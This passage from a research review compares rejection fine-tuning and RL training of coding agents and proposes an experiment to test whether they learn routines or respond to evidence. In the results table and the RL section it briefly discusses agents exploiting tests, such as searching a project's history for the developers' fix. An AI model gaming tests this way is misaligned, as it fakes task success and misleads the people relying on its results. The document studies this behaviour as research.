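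| Stopping | 60% of the SWE-smith student's own submissions were correct, but limits ended many other runs | Explicit endings 88.3% → 91.9% (*LEGO-RL*); share of submissions that are correct: empty |
| Exploiting tests | Empty | Developers report cases, but no comparison with RFT |

The two columns use the same kind of measure only in the first row, where the models started from very different rates, 94.4% and 6.7%. Differences between the columns are therefore not evidence that the methods differ.

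### Does RFT teach a routine or a response to evidence?

A student that has learned to keep trying might be copying the pattern of editing, testing and editing again from its training runs, or it might be using the test results to decide what to do next. Its runs would contain many retries in either case, but it would stop retrying once its patch worked only if it was using the test results.

The best evidence for copying is the SWE-smith student trained on issues that contained a failing test. It often skipped the reproduction script even when the issue had no such test. Coding agents in general also seem to follow fixed routines. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation however complex the task was, and weak agents 12% to 19%. But those agents had many kinds of training, so this finding isn't evidence about RFT in particular.

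However, the RFT loss depends on what the agent has just read. Suppose Python rejects `\z` in one training run and the teacher corrects the pattern, while in another run Python reports a missing import and the teacher adds it. No fixed sequence of commands predicts both repairs, so the student can lower its loss only by using the error message. This could explain why the students trained on satellite-data runs with visible errors and repairs made fewer errors than those trained on error-free runs.

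The two arguments are compatible. RFT may teach a student to respond only to evidence that varied in its training runs. The SWE-smith student, for example, was trained only on issues with a failing test. If this is right, training on more varied situations would make a student more responsive than adding successful runs of the same kind. This is conjecture, but builders could test it easily by training on a mix of issues with and without failing tests.

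### Does RL make agents more goal-directed?

Here, an agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their effect on the result and chooses different ones when that effect changes.

The best argument that RL encourages exploration is that it reinforces each habit according to how well it works for the student. An RFT student may copy a strong teacher's shortcut, such as editing a settings file without reading it, even if the student often guesses the file's contents wrong. Under RL, those wrong guesses lead to failed runs, so training shifts the student towards reading the file first. The results from Ye and colleagues fit this argument, since a reward based only on passing was enough to increase exploration, and runs got longer on some kinds of task and shorter on others.

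However, RL could also produce a better fixed routine. If reading files usually helps, an agent that always reads twice as many will pass more tests, even if the extra reading is pointless on some tasks. GRPO also gives every step in a successful run the same credit, so harmless but useless habits can become more common along with useful ones. By the end of training, the *LEGO-RL* agent read back an edited file in almost every run, which may be good practice but shows little adaptation to the task.

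The FC-SWE results are the strongest evidence against the general claim. The agent trained with ordinary GRPO seemed to do worse when it was told why its last patch failed. A goal-directed agent should do at least as well with that information, because it can ignore it if it doesn't help.

Exploiting tests also doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a passing result by any means or following a learned routine. An agent that searches the project's history for the fix could be doing either. If the search is a routine, the agent would do it even where it had never helped.

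The evidence shows that RL changes habits and that directly rewarding a skill improves it a good deal. The evidence doesn't yet show that RL agents are more goal-directed than RFT agents of the same strength.

### An experiment that could settle it

The training could follow the matched comparison described earlier, of repeated RFT, full GRPO and GRPO without failed runs, with a single round of RFT added. But counting habits in the resulting agents' own runs wouldn't be enough, because each agent gets into different situations. Researchers would need to put all of them in the same situation and change one piece of evidence at a time:

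1. Stop a run just after an agent has tested a patch. Give every trained agent the same history, but show a failing result in one copy and a passing result in the other.
2. Count how often each agent edits the patch again. Its response to the evidence is the share that edit after a failure minus the share that edit after a pass.
3. Remove the usual way of running the tests but leave another way that rarely appeared in training. A goal-directed agent should find it more often than one that has learned a routine.
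4. Leave the developers' fix in the history of some projects and only useless history in others. After a few searches that find nothing, an agent that searches only because it helps should stop.

An agent that edits 80% of the time after both failures and passes has a response of 0 points, even if it looks persistent. An agent that edits 90% of the time after a failure and 20% of the time after a pass has a response of 70 points.

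The changed evidence must point to a different action. Liufu and colleagues swapped the test output between failed attempts at the same issue, but the result was inconclusive because different wrong patches often fail the same tests.

Two measures from Badertdinov and Golubev would help separate useful persistence from waste. One counts how often an agent immediately repeats a failed command and fails again. If command A fails twice, B fails once, and A then succeeds, the count is one. The other counts the actions after the last edit to the source code or the last passing test, whichever comes later.

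The scaffold and the model's reasoning setting must also stay the same, because habits can change without any training. Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest and highest effort settings. The average run grew from 31.3 actions at the lowest setting to 54.4 at the highest, and the share of runs in which the model tried to review its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

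If repeated RFT and full GRPO gave equally strong responses, RL's higher scores would need another explanation, such as better patches. If GRPO without failed runs matched full GRPO and beat a single round of RFT, fresh runs would matter more than learning from failures. If the RL agents responded well to familiar errors but not to the missing test command, they would have learned a better routine rather than learned to pursue the goal more generally.
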